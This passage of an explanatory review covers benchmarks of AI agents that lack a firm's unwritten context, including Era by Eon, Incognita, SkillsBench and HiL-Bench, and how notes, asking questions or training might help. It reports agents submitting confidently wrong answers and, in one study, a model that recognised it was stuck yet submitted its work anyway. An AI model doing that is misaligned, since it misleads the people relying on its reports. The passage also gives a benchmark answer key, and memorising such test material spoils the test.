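2. Gong holds 23 recorded calls with Dovewood. At the end of the one on 22 August 2024, the salesperson Ana Dalewick offers a credit that she admits "is not in the contract paperwork yet". It is five percentage points for each calendar month of the term in which Dovewood opened an urgent ticket, up to a maximum of fifteen, starting from the first such month.
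3. Dalewick gives no dates, so the agent has to look in Zendesk. Dovewood opened eleven tickets, and four were urgent: on 6 December 2023, 1 March 2024, 31 May 2024 and 18 September 2024.
4. These fall in four different months. Four times five is 20, which is over the limit, so the credit is 15%.
5. The first urgent ticket was in December 2023, so the credit starts then. From December 2023 to September 2024, counting both, is ten months.

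The correct answer is therefore 15%, from December 2023, for ten months. Dovewood's last urgent ticket, opened nearly four weeks after the call, doesn't change this, because three months were already enough to reach the limit.

The arithmetic is easy, and so is finding the promise for an agent that looks for it. The program added Dalewick's remark to the end of an existing call, and nobody mentions a credit anywhere else in the 23 transcripts, so a search for the word "credit" would find it at once. Even so, the twelve agents that Gruenbaum and colleagues tested answered this question correctly in only 10 of 36 attempts, and the hard part seems to be doubting the zero in the contract record. Promises in a real firm are usually harder to find. A salesperson might hint at a discount on one call and settle the amount over lunch.

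The question also assumes that the company honours what its salespeople promise. Dalewick made the offer aloud and it never reached the contract, so a real employee might dispute that Dovewood is "actually owed" the money. In a real firm, lawyers might have to decide, or there might be an unwritten custom that everyone in sales knows. An agent that found the remark and still answered zero would get no marks, though its answer might be defensible.

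### Strong models that looked alike

Gruenbaum and colleagues ran six models, each with two agent programs, one that lets the model write and run code and one that does not. Each of the twelve resulting agents tried every hidden-fact question three times, for 24 runs per agent. A run counted as correct only if every part of the answer was right. The agents tried each fully specified question once, but the Claude models did so only with the program that runs code.

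| Model | Fully specified, with code (of 27) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) | Hidden facts, without code (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top four models are within three answers of one another on the fully specified questions but differ widely on hidden facts. Claude Fable 5.1 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 both answered 25 of the 27 fully specified questions correctly, but Fable got 15 or 18 of the 24 hidden-fact runs right and Sonnet got only 6. A firm that compared the two only on fully specified questions would see no reason to pay more for Fable.

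GPT-6 Astra answered 24 of the 27 fully specified questions with code and 8 without it. On hidden facts, its results were about the same either way. A script can go through thousands of records in seconds, but somebody still has to decide which records matter.

These results support the view that a better model can partly make up for missing notes. No one told Fable about Dalewick's promise, yet without code it correctly answered all four questions that depend on a remark in every run. In the question about an old report, the agent has to work out from a review of one salesperson's deals how the company calculates the sales it can count on, then redo the calculation with today's figures. Fable and Astra got this right in all twelve of their attempts, and the other four models never did. A firm would have to write the method down for a weaker model, but could apparently leave it in the old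 report for Fable or Astra.

Here, what looks like a context bottleneck for a weak model is partly a reasoning problem. However, the comparison does not cleanly test either context or reasoning, because the fully specified questions differ from the hidden-fact questions in other ways too. Gruenbaum and colleagues also did not rerun the agents with the hidden facts supplied, as the two-by-two test would require.

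### Stopping at a plausible record

The average conceals large differences between the eight questions.

| Question | What the agent has to work out | Correct runs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Departed contact | Which regular participant in a customer's calls has left, and when | 21 |
| Dropped expansion | Which outage made a customer cancel a purchase | 13 |
| Pipeline | How an old report calculated expected sales, and what the method gives today | 12 |
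| Lost deal | Which planned feature a customer was waiting for when a sale fell through | 10 |
| Service credit | What discount a salesperson promised on a call | 10 |
| Conflicting amounts | Which of two sales systems the company's forecast relies on | 7 |
| Signed proposal | Which of three renewal offers a customer signed | 1 |
| Roadmap | Which engineer has the most planned work, when one of two lists is out of date | 0 |

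In the last three questions, the agent has to choose between similar records. For the conflicting amounts, a field in one sales system names the other system as the one to trust, and Fable found that field every time. The signed proposal and the roadmap have no such label, so the agent has to notice the relevant dates and see why they matter. Each renewal offer gives the last day its price is valid, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. Jira holds two lists of planned work, an old one that stopped changing on a certain day and a new one that is still in use.

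Twelve agents tried each of the two questions three times, and only one of the 72 runs produced a correct answer. (The abstract gives the total as 84, apparently by mistake.) That answer came from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weakest models in the test, so it may have been luck. All six of Fable's failures without code were on these two questions.

Lack of time or tools doesn't explain why the strongest agents failed these questions. Fable and Astra averaged between 7 and 17 tool calls on each, fewer than on any of the other six, where they averaged between 17 and 109. They also never declined to answer these questions, although Astra declined in 10 of its 48 runs, all on other questions. Astra seems to decline when it can't find an answer, but here it found a wrong one straight away.

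The agents did worse on the renewal offers than they would have by guessing. An agent that picked one of the three offers at random and copied its terms correctly would be right about 12 times in 36. A few runs failed because a weak model never reached an answer, but these are too few to explain the result, so something must have drawn the agents to the wrong offers. Gruenbaum and colleagues kept no record of the answers, so we can't tell which offers the agents chose. They may have opened only the most recent one.

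These failures differ slightly. Nothing in the roadmap question indicates that there are two lists, so an agent that finds one has no obvious reason to look for another. The proposal question makes clear that there were several rounds of offers, so the agents must have known they had to choose between them, and they chose on poor evidence.

*PRAXIS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes a similar mistake. An agent had to write part of a program without knowing two undocumented agreements about how the program's parts work together. It never looked for them, and its reasoning showed no sign that it thought anything was missing. It confidently submitted well-formed code that failed every test. *PRAXIS* argues that an agent in this position has no cue to investigate further. That may be true of some code, but it is a less convincing explanation for the mistake in *Era by Eon*, where the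 agents could open the records containing the dates that mattered.

For a firm, this kind of mistake is worse than a failure the agent admits. If an agent reports that it can't find out what Dovewood is owed, someone will ask Dalewick. But if it reports a credit of zero and cites the contract, the answer looks well supported and probably goes straight to the customer.

### How far eight questions can take us

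Gruenbaum and colleagues tested only one generated company, using eight questions, and asking each question three times adds less information than it seems to. Without code, Fable answered six questions correctly every time and the other two never, so its score of 18 out of 24 should be read as 6 out of 8. The researchers' confidence interval of 55% to 88% for Fable's success rate is too narrow because it treats the 24 runs as independent. The gap between Fable and Sonnet is still large enough to take seriously, but the one between Fable and Astra may be due to chance.

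No one has tried the eight questions on people. This matters most for the roadmap question, which no agent answered correctly in 36 attempts. Experienced employees might get it right at once, which would make it a good example of a human advantage. They might also fail, or argue that the question is unfair. Gruenbaum and colleagues work for Eon, which developed the benchmark and has some interest in it being hard.

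It is unclear whether agents would find real firms easier or harder. The generated company's records are unusually tidy, so the few conflicts in them are there for a reason. Real records are full of inconsistencies, most of which don't matter, and an agent that investigated every one would never finish. But a real move from one list to another leaves more evidence than a date, because people announce it, complain about it, and keep asking each other for the new link.

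The most important limit of *Era by Eon* is that, by design, every hidden fact can be recovered from the records, because otherwise code could not compute the answer. The test therefore cannot show how agents handle facts that exist only in someone's head. If Dalewick had made her promise over lunch and nobody had recorded it, even the best possible agent with access to every system would have answered zero.

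### Knowledge spread over six participants

When no record reveals a fact, an agent has to get it from someone. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) tested how agents cope when they don't know whom to ask. Their system, Incognita, uses eighteen customer-service tasks from an existing online retail benchmark. They kept the tasks and the standard for success the same and changed only how the agent could access information and tools.

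In the simplest arrangement, the agent has all fifteen tools and needs to talk only to the customer. In another, a single helper called Vega has all the tools and the related knowledge, and the agent has to send it requests. In the hardest, the tools and knowledge are divided among six helpers with uninformative names such as Aster and Boreal. The agent isn't told which helper does what, and each helper deals only with its own area and never refers the agent to another. Language models play the customer and all the helpers, and the customer reveals each fact only when the agent asks for it.

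Four OpenAI models attempted every task three times in each arrangement. Hsu and Lu also ran the tasks in the original benchmark as a check, bringing the total to 864 trials. On average, the models succeeded in 83% of trials with their own tools, 74% with one helper and 45% with six. Hsu and Lu chose one helper versus six as the main comparison before running the experiment.

| Model | Successes with one helper (of 54) | Successes with six helpers (of 54) |
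|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 35 |

All four models did worse with six helpers than with one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well with one helper, but with six, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded five times as often. The losses for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are too large to be explained by chance. The two newer models each lost 11 percentage points, but with only eighteen tasks, that result is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about a third.

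The pattern is much like the one in *Era by Eon*. Stronger models do far better than weaker ones when information is hard to get, even if they perform about the same when it is easy to get. Both results count against a simple version of the claim that context, not reasoning, is the bottleneck, because better models also seem to be better at obtaining context.

Of the 118 failures with six helpers, 94 ended without the agent trying to change the shop's records. In 72 of those, the agent approached a helper who could supply a fact it needed but did not get that fact. In just 12, it never approached the right helper for anything it lacked. With their own tools, the models failed 36 times, usually because they had the information but took the wrong action.

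Hsu and Lu warn that their data can't show that the agents were bad at asking questions. The helpers were also language models, running GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning turned off, and some may have misunderstood a good question or refused a reasonable request. Using six helpers instead of one gives these mistakes more chances to happen. No person checked the conversations to see whether the agents or the helpers were at fault.

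Hsu and Lu also point out that they changed six things at once. With six helpers, there are more participants to write to, no description of who does what, narrower roles, refusals of anything outside a helper's area, no referrals, and more language models in the conversation. Any of these could have caused much of the drop. The missing referrals seem especially artificial. In most offices, someone who can't answer a question about pensions will know who handles them, and a newcomer finds the right person in two or three steps. In the experiment, a helper who received a misdirected question neither answered it nor said whom to ask, and with six helpers the agents asked between five and seven such questions per trial.

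The experiment also gives each helper the tools for its own area, so the agent has to get the right helper both to share information and to act for it. Agents often contacted helpers but got no further. Even GPT-5.2 contacted at least 62% of the helpers it needed, but it got only 27% of them to carry out the necessary step, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving the agent all the tools and leaving only the knowledge with the helpers would show how much of the difficulty comes from knowledge alone.

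There are also narrower reasons for caution. All four models come from one company. After the first batch of trials, Hsu and Lu found that they had copied the customer's side of eight of the eighteen tasks incorrectly, and they had to correct and rerun those tasks. The helpers' knowledge is also ordinary shop data stored in a database, so the experiment tests access to knowledge rather than knowledge that nobody has written down.

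GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both this experiment and *Era by Eon*. It succeeded in 65% of trials when it had to figure out how to work with six unfamiliar helpers, but in at most 2 of 24 runs when it had to uncover a hidden fact. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but much of the gap may come from whether the agent can tell that it needs to ask someone. This is clear from the start to an agent with no tools and a list of six strangers, whereas an agent that opens Dovewood's contract finds a zero in the right field and has nothing prompting it to keep looking.

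## Does supplying the context, or letting agents ask for it, close the gap?

One line in Dovewood's customer file about the promised service credit would probably have kept most agents in *Era by Eon* from making their mistake, but somebody would have had to write it. Without it, an agent could have asked the salesperson, or worked on enough accounts to learn that her promises rarely appear in the contract. Researchers have run controlled tests of written notes and of asking, though mostly with public knowledge or simulated people. They have done much less to test whether an agent can learn a job by doing it.

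### Skills

Many programmers keep an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in a project's repository. The agent's software puts the whole file in the context window at the start of each session. Agents can also use skills, which are folders of instructions, each for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the rest only if the job seems to need it, so a firm can keep many skills without filling the window. By spring 2026 people had published about two million skills, including some duplicates.

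*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work. People had written the skills for that kind of work. Each of 18 combinations of model and agent program attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, and automatic tests marked the results. The average pass rate was 33.9% without the skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

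These results provide real data for the two-by-two comparison of context and model. The three models below all ran in the same agent program, OpenHands.

| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain from skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 points |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 points |

Giving M2.7 skills adds about 17 points, more than the 11.6 points gained by upgrading to its successor, M3, without skills. Doing both adds 34.9 points, 6.5 more than the sum of the separate gains. But switching from M2.7 to GPT-5.5 adds about 33 points, twice what skills add to M2.7, whether both models have skills or neither does. So whether context is the bottleneck on these tasks depends on which better model is available.

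The average gain is probably too high, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills also contain general expertise, which contributors took from public repositories or their own experience. Such a skill might explain how to read a regulatory filing, but not why one company's start dates are wrong. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in software (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). This suggests the skills mostly filled gaps in what the models had learnt from public text.

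Agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills at all. With three of the combinations, Li and colleagues had the agent write skills for each task and then attempt it using only those, which lowered pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points. The drop was only 1.3 points in the first version of the experiment, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills. Some agents never opened what they had written, and some followed instructions that were wrong but stated with confidence. The agents wrote these skills before trying the task, so they had learnt nothing new to put in them. Notes that an agent makes after someone corrects it might work much better.

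Writing more doesn't seem to help either. Compact and standard-length skills raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while comprehensive ones added only 0.7. The comprehensive skills were for different tasks, though, which may explain part of the difference. A large collection of skills is also harder to use because the agent has to choose from it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the tasks under more realistic conditions, and performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide for themselves which skills to load, with unrelated ones mixed in.

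### Instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found instruction files much less effective. It tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Compared with having no file, model-generated files lowered success rates by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' own files raised them by 2.4%. None of these differences is statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

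The generated files also raised costs by 20% or more. The agents followed the instructions, so they ran more tests and read more files. For example, they used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't.

It isn't surprising that the generated files didn't help, because the model wrote them from a repository the agent could already read. The developers' files could have contained unwritten knowledge, but the tasks gave agents little reason to use it. Many of the original issues in the lesser-known projects were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them as precise specifications, using the solution the developers had accepted. The task descriptions therefore supplied most of what the agent needed to know, whether or not it had a file. The marking also checked only whether the code worked, not whether a maintainer would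 have accepted it. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend writing down requirements that are specific to a project and missing from its other documents.

Bakal cites another study in which instruction files cut agents' running time by 28%, so even the effect on effort is unsettled. Bakal's own evidence comes from Yahoo, which gave its agents 87 skills containing the company's practices. These are much closer to tacit context than anything in *SkillsBench*. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them 2.6 hours a week on average. But nobody timed the work, and the developers in METR's randomised trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

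### Changing the format or removing the paper

Two other experiments seem to suggest that the model matters far more than the context. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested 11 models that used written descriptions of databases, mostly to answer questions by writing queries. The 9,649 runs varied the format and size of the descriptions, and whether the model received the whole text or had to search files for what it needed. Average accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 75.4% across the four formats, which was not a significant difference. Searching files raised accuracy by 2.7 points for the leading companies' models and lowered it by 7.7 points for the open models, on average. The strongest group of models was 21 points more accurate than the open ones.

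Every model in the query experiment had access to the same information about the database, so the results show that models differ in how well they use context they already have, especially on hard questions. All groups answered at least 94% of the simplest questions correctly, but on the hardest, the strongest group answered 64% correctly and the open models 27%. The results give a firm little reason to worry about file formats, but they do not show how a model would cope if half the database were undocumented.

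Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, did remove information. They asked Claude Opus 5 to build simple prediction methods that could compete with the deep learning methods in published scientific papers. They scored each attempt as

*S* = (*m*<sub>simple</sub> − *m*<sub>trivial</sub>) / (*m*<sub>deep</sub> − *m*<sub>trivial</sub>)

where each *m* is a method's performance. A trivial method might always guess the average. A score of 0 means the model's method was no better than that, and a score of 1 means it matched the published one.

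On nine tasks, the median score was 0.88 when the model had the paper's text and all the data. Without the text it was 0.83 or 0.82, depending on what else the researchers removed. With a tenth of the training data it was 0.62, and with none it was 0.17. Nine tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the text, and the model may already have seen some of the papers during its own training.

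The model could mostly do without the text because it could work out a good method from the data, but it had no substitute for the data itself. A firm's private facts are more like the data, since the model has never read them and often can't work them out. This experiment therefore shows only that some written context is redundant, not that missing context is harmless.

### Noticing that something is missing

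A note is useful only if its author foresaw what an agent would need. Letting the agent ask avoids this problem, but the agent must notice that it lacks a fact, ask a question that brings it out, and use the answer.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these abilities on 500 software issues. One model shortened each issue, removing details such as error messages, and a second model, which had the full version, played the user. When the instructions required agents to ask questions, their success rates rose by up to 74% relative to working from the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full issue. But without explicit encouragement, the models generally didn't ask. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that answers can make up for much of what is missing from a request.

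The gaps are harder to notice in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 300 database and software tasks has three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. For example, one task asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents often discover a blocker only after starting work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task but not explore the database, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

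Agents can use a tool to ask a simulated human for help. A language model plays the human, comparing each question with a list of blockers and giving the answer only if the question targets one of them. The table shows how often each model completed a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, told everything | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, told everything | Software tasks, must ask |
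|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops exaggerate how bad the models are at asking, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never completed without help, and an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers will resolve all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

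They therefore also score the questions themselves. If *P* is the share of questions that target a blocker and *R* is the share of blockers resolved, the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An agent that asks about everything scores poorly. If it resolves 80% of blockers but only 8% of its questions target one, it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on database tasks, 57.5%, but scored only 29.9% on software tasks.

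The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing the gap. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A firm might reasonably insist that an agent stop and ask when it recognises that it is stuck.

Newer models still ask few clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Across all tasks, the models asked 609 questions. Of these, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

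### Choosing what to ask

People would soon stop replying to an agent that asked about everything. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents ask about the facts that matter, using 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. In one task, vehicle 1's recorded return deadline is 11:40, but the operator, who is in charge, knows that today it must be back by 10:00. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, which sounds equally important but doesn't change the best plan.

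Tang and colleagues give an impossible plan a loss of 1. The loss of any other plan is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. They then calculate how much it can cost not to know a fact:

Δ = min<sub>*x*</sub> max{ℓ(*x*; without the fact), ℓ(*x*; with the fact)}

Here ℓ is the loss and *x* is a plan. The formula finds the plan whose worse case is least bad, and Δ is the loss in that case. If Δ is zero, one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, so the agent doesn't need to ask. The deadline for vehicle 1 has a Δ of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that already knows every other hidden fact. The value of a question therefore depends on what the agent already knows.

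When GPT-6.1 Sol had every fact, the average loss of its first plan was 0.03. When it had to ask, the loss was 0.60, and 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the loss was 0.26 with every fact and 0.82 when it had to ask. Supplying the facts reduced the loss by about 0.57 for either model, while switching from DeepSeek to GPT reduced it by only about 0.22.

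Context is therefore the bottleneck on these tasks. But Tang and colleagues deliberately hid facts that affect the plan, so their results don't show how often ordinary work depends on such facts.

The models were only slightly better at uncovering relevant facts than similar but irrelevant ones. Three of the four models asked regularly. They learnt 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant ones. On larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learnt only 37% of the relevant facts. The rules made asking harder than it would usually be at work, because the operator answered only questions about specific things. The operator gave no useful answer to "Is there anything else I should know?", though many real dispatchers would have mentioned the early return.

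Real people can be less helpful than simulated users in other ways. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. For their main results, they used a simulated operator adjusted to behave more like the people. Studies with more helpful simulated users, such as *Ambig-SWE*, may therefore overstate how much asking helps.

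Unwritten rules are a particular problem, because an agent can finish its work without discovering that it broke one. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 20 combinations of model and agent program on 48 tasks, removing or blurring the goal, the context or the constraints. Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and nobody replied. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

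Huang and colleagues then estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped. For each run in which an agent had asked for clarification, they substituted the same agent's average result with full instructions. Much of the unfinished work was then completed, but most of the rule violations remained, presumably because an agent seldom asks about a rule it has never heard of.

Training can make models better at asking for missing context. Trinh and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a reward for resolving more of the blockers. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training it only on database work also improved its questions on software work, so it seems to have learnt something general about recognising gaps. Li, Wu and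 Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone made models either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to help. They also used training, rewarding questions whose answers made the correct result more likely. Part of the remaining difficulty therefore comes from the models, even when only a person knows the missing fact.

### Agents that interview staff

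A firm can also send an agent to collect knowledge before anyone needs it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent designed to find out what a database table means. It starts with a junior employee, asks a question, updates its description of the table and scores the description out of ten. It then decides whether to continue the conversation or move on. If an employee recommends a colleague, the agent puts that colleague at the top of its list.

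Zuin and colleagues tested the agent in 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 employees. At first one employee knew everything about the table. The facts then spread from person to person, and each person became less likely to pass them on over time. The agent often managed without the first employee, whom it reached in only 14% of runs in the largest companies. In 94.9% of all runs, its final description mentioned every column of the table.

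The agent knew the column names from the start, so that success rate is less impressive than it sounds. A model that compared the descriptions with the originals gave them 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.7 for coherence. GPT-4o mini simulated all the employees, using facts that the researchers had put in their instructions. The test therefore didn't cover knowledge that had never been put into words, facts that employees had forgotten, or employees who feared for their jobs. Kunumi, the research company where the researchers work, has begun trying the agent with real employees. The researchers report better documentation but give no figures.

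Sundaresan's Hivemind shares context between AI assistants without interviews. Suppose Bob solves a login problem with his assistant, which saves the reasoning in his private notes. When Alice has the same problem three months later, her assistant finds the answer in Bob's notes and tells her where it came from, without anyone interrupting Bob. A central server helps the assistants find one another but doesn't hold the notes. The design also allows for teams that use different names for the same thing.

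Hivemind exists only as a prototype, and Sundaresan leaves measuring its benefits to future work. Hivemind can pass on only what people have already revealed while working with an assistant. If the benefits administrator never discusses the payroll changeover with her assistant, no colleague's assistant will find it. Sundaresan therefore claims only that Hivemind reaches Collins's relational kind of tacit knowledge, not bodily skills or knowledge that belongs to a group.

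### Notes or new weights

An agent that asks the administrator about the changeover should not have to ask again next month. It can save the answer in its notes, or a developer can update the model's weights.

Notes enter the context window without changing the model, and an employee can read, correct or delete them. But the agent has to find a note when it's needed, and a note can record only what someone can put into words. Patel's comparison with learning the saxophone from written instructions illustrates this second limitation.

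Updating the weights means training the model further. A formula *L*, called the loss, measures the model's errors on some examples, and each step of training changes the weights *w* slightly to reduce them:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>old</sub> − *η*∇*L*(*w*<sub>old</sub>)

The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which the errors grow fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. The model can then use what it learnt without looking anything up. It may also gain an ability that nobody has fully described, as Qwen3 did when it learnt when to ask.

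But new training can erase earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because many skills share the same weights, and *L* counts only errors on the new examples. Suppose a model has two weights, multiplies each of two inputs by its weight, and adds the results. With weights of 1 and 1, it correctly turns the inputs (1, 1) into 2. We now train it to turn (1, 0) into 3. The second input is zero, so training changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The model gets the new example right, but it now turns (1, 1) into 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both examples right, but training on the new one alone will not produce them.

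Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones or by penalising changes to weights that mattered before. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small addition, as Trinh and colleagues did with Qwen3. Removing the addition restores the old model, but the addition can still interfere with other skills while it is in use. A firm that buys its model from a developer usually has none of the old examples and may have very few new ones. Trinh and colleagues used 120 tasks for each round of training, but the payroll changeover happened only once. Confidential facts are also harder to protect in a shared model, because a firm can restrict who reads a note more easily than it can stop the model from revealing what it has learnt.

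Notes are therefore the better choice for facts like the changeover, and most recent systems for sharing what agents learn at work use something similar. The systems Sundaresan reviews include one that merges agents' stored knowledge and another that saves agents' past attempts for others to reuse. Some teams at one company have a shared memory for their coding agents, but nobody has yet evaluated whether it is useful.

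Continual learning beyond saving notes seems unsolved, since Patel was still complaining of its absence in November 2026. Most of the tests above can't show whether agents improve with practice, because each attempt starts afresh. A new employee would normally improve over 87 attempts at related jobs, but *SkillsBench* gives agents no chance to do so.

### What each remedy reaches

On the five-step scale, the remedies reach different kinds of knowledge, and none has good evidence behind it at every step.

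| Step | Writing it down | Asking | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated in a document | Short, relevant instructions help; repeating what the agent can already read adds little | Seldom necessary | Notes can record where to look |
| 2. Implied by scattered records | A note spares the agent the detective work | Works if the agent doubts the obvious record | A saved correction can prevent the same mistake |
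| 3. Known to a person who would say it if asked | Works if that person foresees the need | Works in simulations when the agent notices the gap; little evidence with real staff | Notes keep the answer for next time |
| 4. Shown only in behaviour | Captures some rules but not the whole skill | An expert may sincerely give a false rule | Needs new weights and many examples or corrections |
| 5. Held by a group and by no single member | Can record how the group reacted before | Members can judge particular cases | Needs a continuing part in the group; these tests do not cover it |

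At step 3 the remedies work best together, because an agent that saves the administrator's answer moves that answer to step 1 for every later case. At step 4 there may be no answer to save, since the veteran who spots doubtful files at a glance can't explain how he does it. But a recording of his daily work might supply the examples that training needs.

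## Can models learn from recorded behaviour what experts cannot say?

For a long time, computers could not spot a doubtful file at a glance, as the veteran does. Programmers had to write down every rule a computer followed, and they could not write down rules that the people who used them could not state. The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, named this obstacle after Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. The obstacle helps explain why computers took over bookkeeping decades before they could recognise a bird or write a persuasive paragraph.

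Machine learning removes part of the obstacle. To build a program that recognises birds, a developer collects labelled photographs and adjusts the program's weights until its answers match the labels, without anyone stating a rule. A model could in principle learn from the veteran's past decisions in the same way. He wouldn't have to explain them, but somebody would need a record of enough decisions and of whatever he was responding to when he made them.

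### Copying an expert step by step

The simplest way to learn from such a record is imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning. For office work on a computer, it has four steps:

1. A program records each situation *s*, such as what is on the screen, together with the action *a* that the expert took next.
2. A developer trains a model to predict the action from the situation.
3. The model does the job itself. Sooner or later it makes a mistake and reaches a situation that the expert never got into, so the record has no example of what to do there.
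4. The expert shows what they would have done in those situations. The developer adds the new examples to the record and trains the model again.

Recording behaviour in a form that models can learn from is harder than it sounds. In *OpenCUA*, an open project for training agents that operate computers, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that they couldn't just save the screen at the moment of each click, because the pointer is often already on the right button and shows the model where to click. They used the last distinct image before the mouse started to move instead.

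In the second step, training reduces a loss such as

*L*(*w*) = −Σ ln *p<sub>w</sub>*(*a* | *s*)

where *p<sub>w</sub>*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a model with weights *w* gives to the expert's actual action. An action to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.1 to the loss, while one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. The formula rewards agreement with the expert and takes no account of why the expert acted.

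The third step causes most of the problems on long jobs. If a model makes an unrecoverable mistake on 2% of steps, it will finish a 30-step job 55% of the time (0.98³⁰) and a 60-step job 30% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that cloning works well for predicting the next few actions but often struggles with these compounding errors, and with long tasks in which an agent has to explore, check its work and recover.

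The fourth step suits knowledge that people can't put into words, because the expert only has to show the right action, but it takes up the expert's time. A less time-consuming remedy is to keep the expert's mistakes in the record. Earlier projects asked people for flawless demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues accepted flawed ones, because a model trained only on perfect work has no examples of noticing and correcting an error.

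### The supplier nobody checks

Even a model that copies every recorded action correctly may learn the wrong rule. Suppose a clerk pays 1,000 invoices a year. She checks each one against a delivery note before paying it, except for the 50 from Harrow, a paper supplier, all for the same weekly order of $300. Two years ago, the purchasing manager told her over the phone that Harrow delivers straight to the print room, where a colleague counts the boxes and rings her if any are missing. The log of her screen shows the 50 skipped checks but not the phone call.

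A model trained on this log has to find a pattern that predicts when she skips the check. Here are three candidates.

| Rule the model might learn | Fits the 50 Harrow invoices? | Fits the other 950? | What it does with a $9,000 invoice from Harrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the check for small invoices | Yes | No, because she checked 200 other small ones | Checks it |
| Skip the check for Harrow | Yes | Yes | Pays it |
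| Skip the check for Harrow's usual order | Yes | Yes | Checks it |

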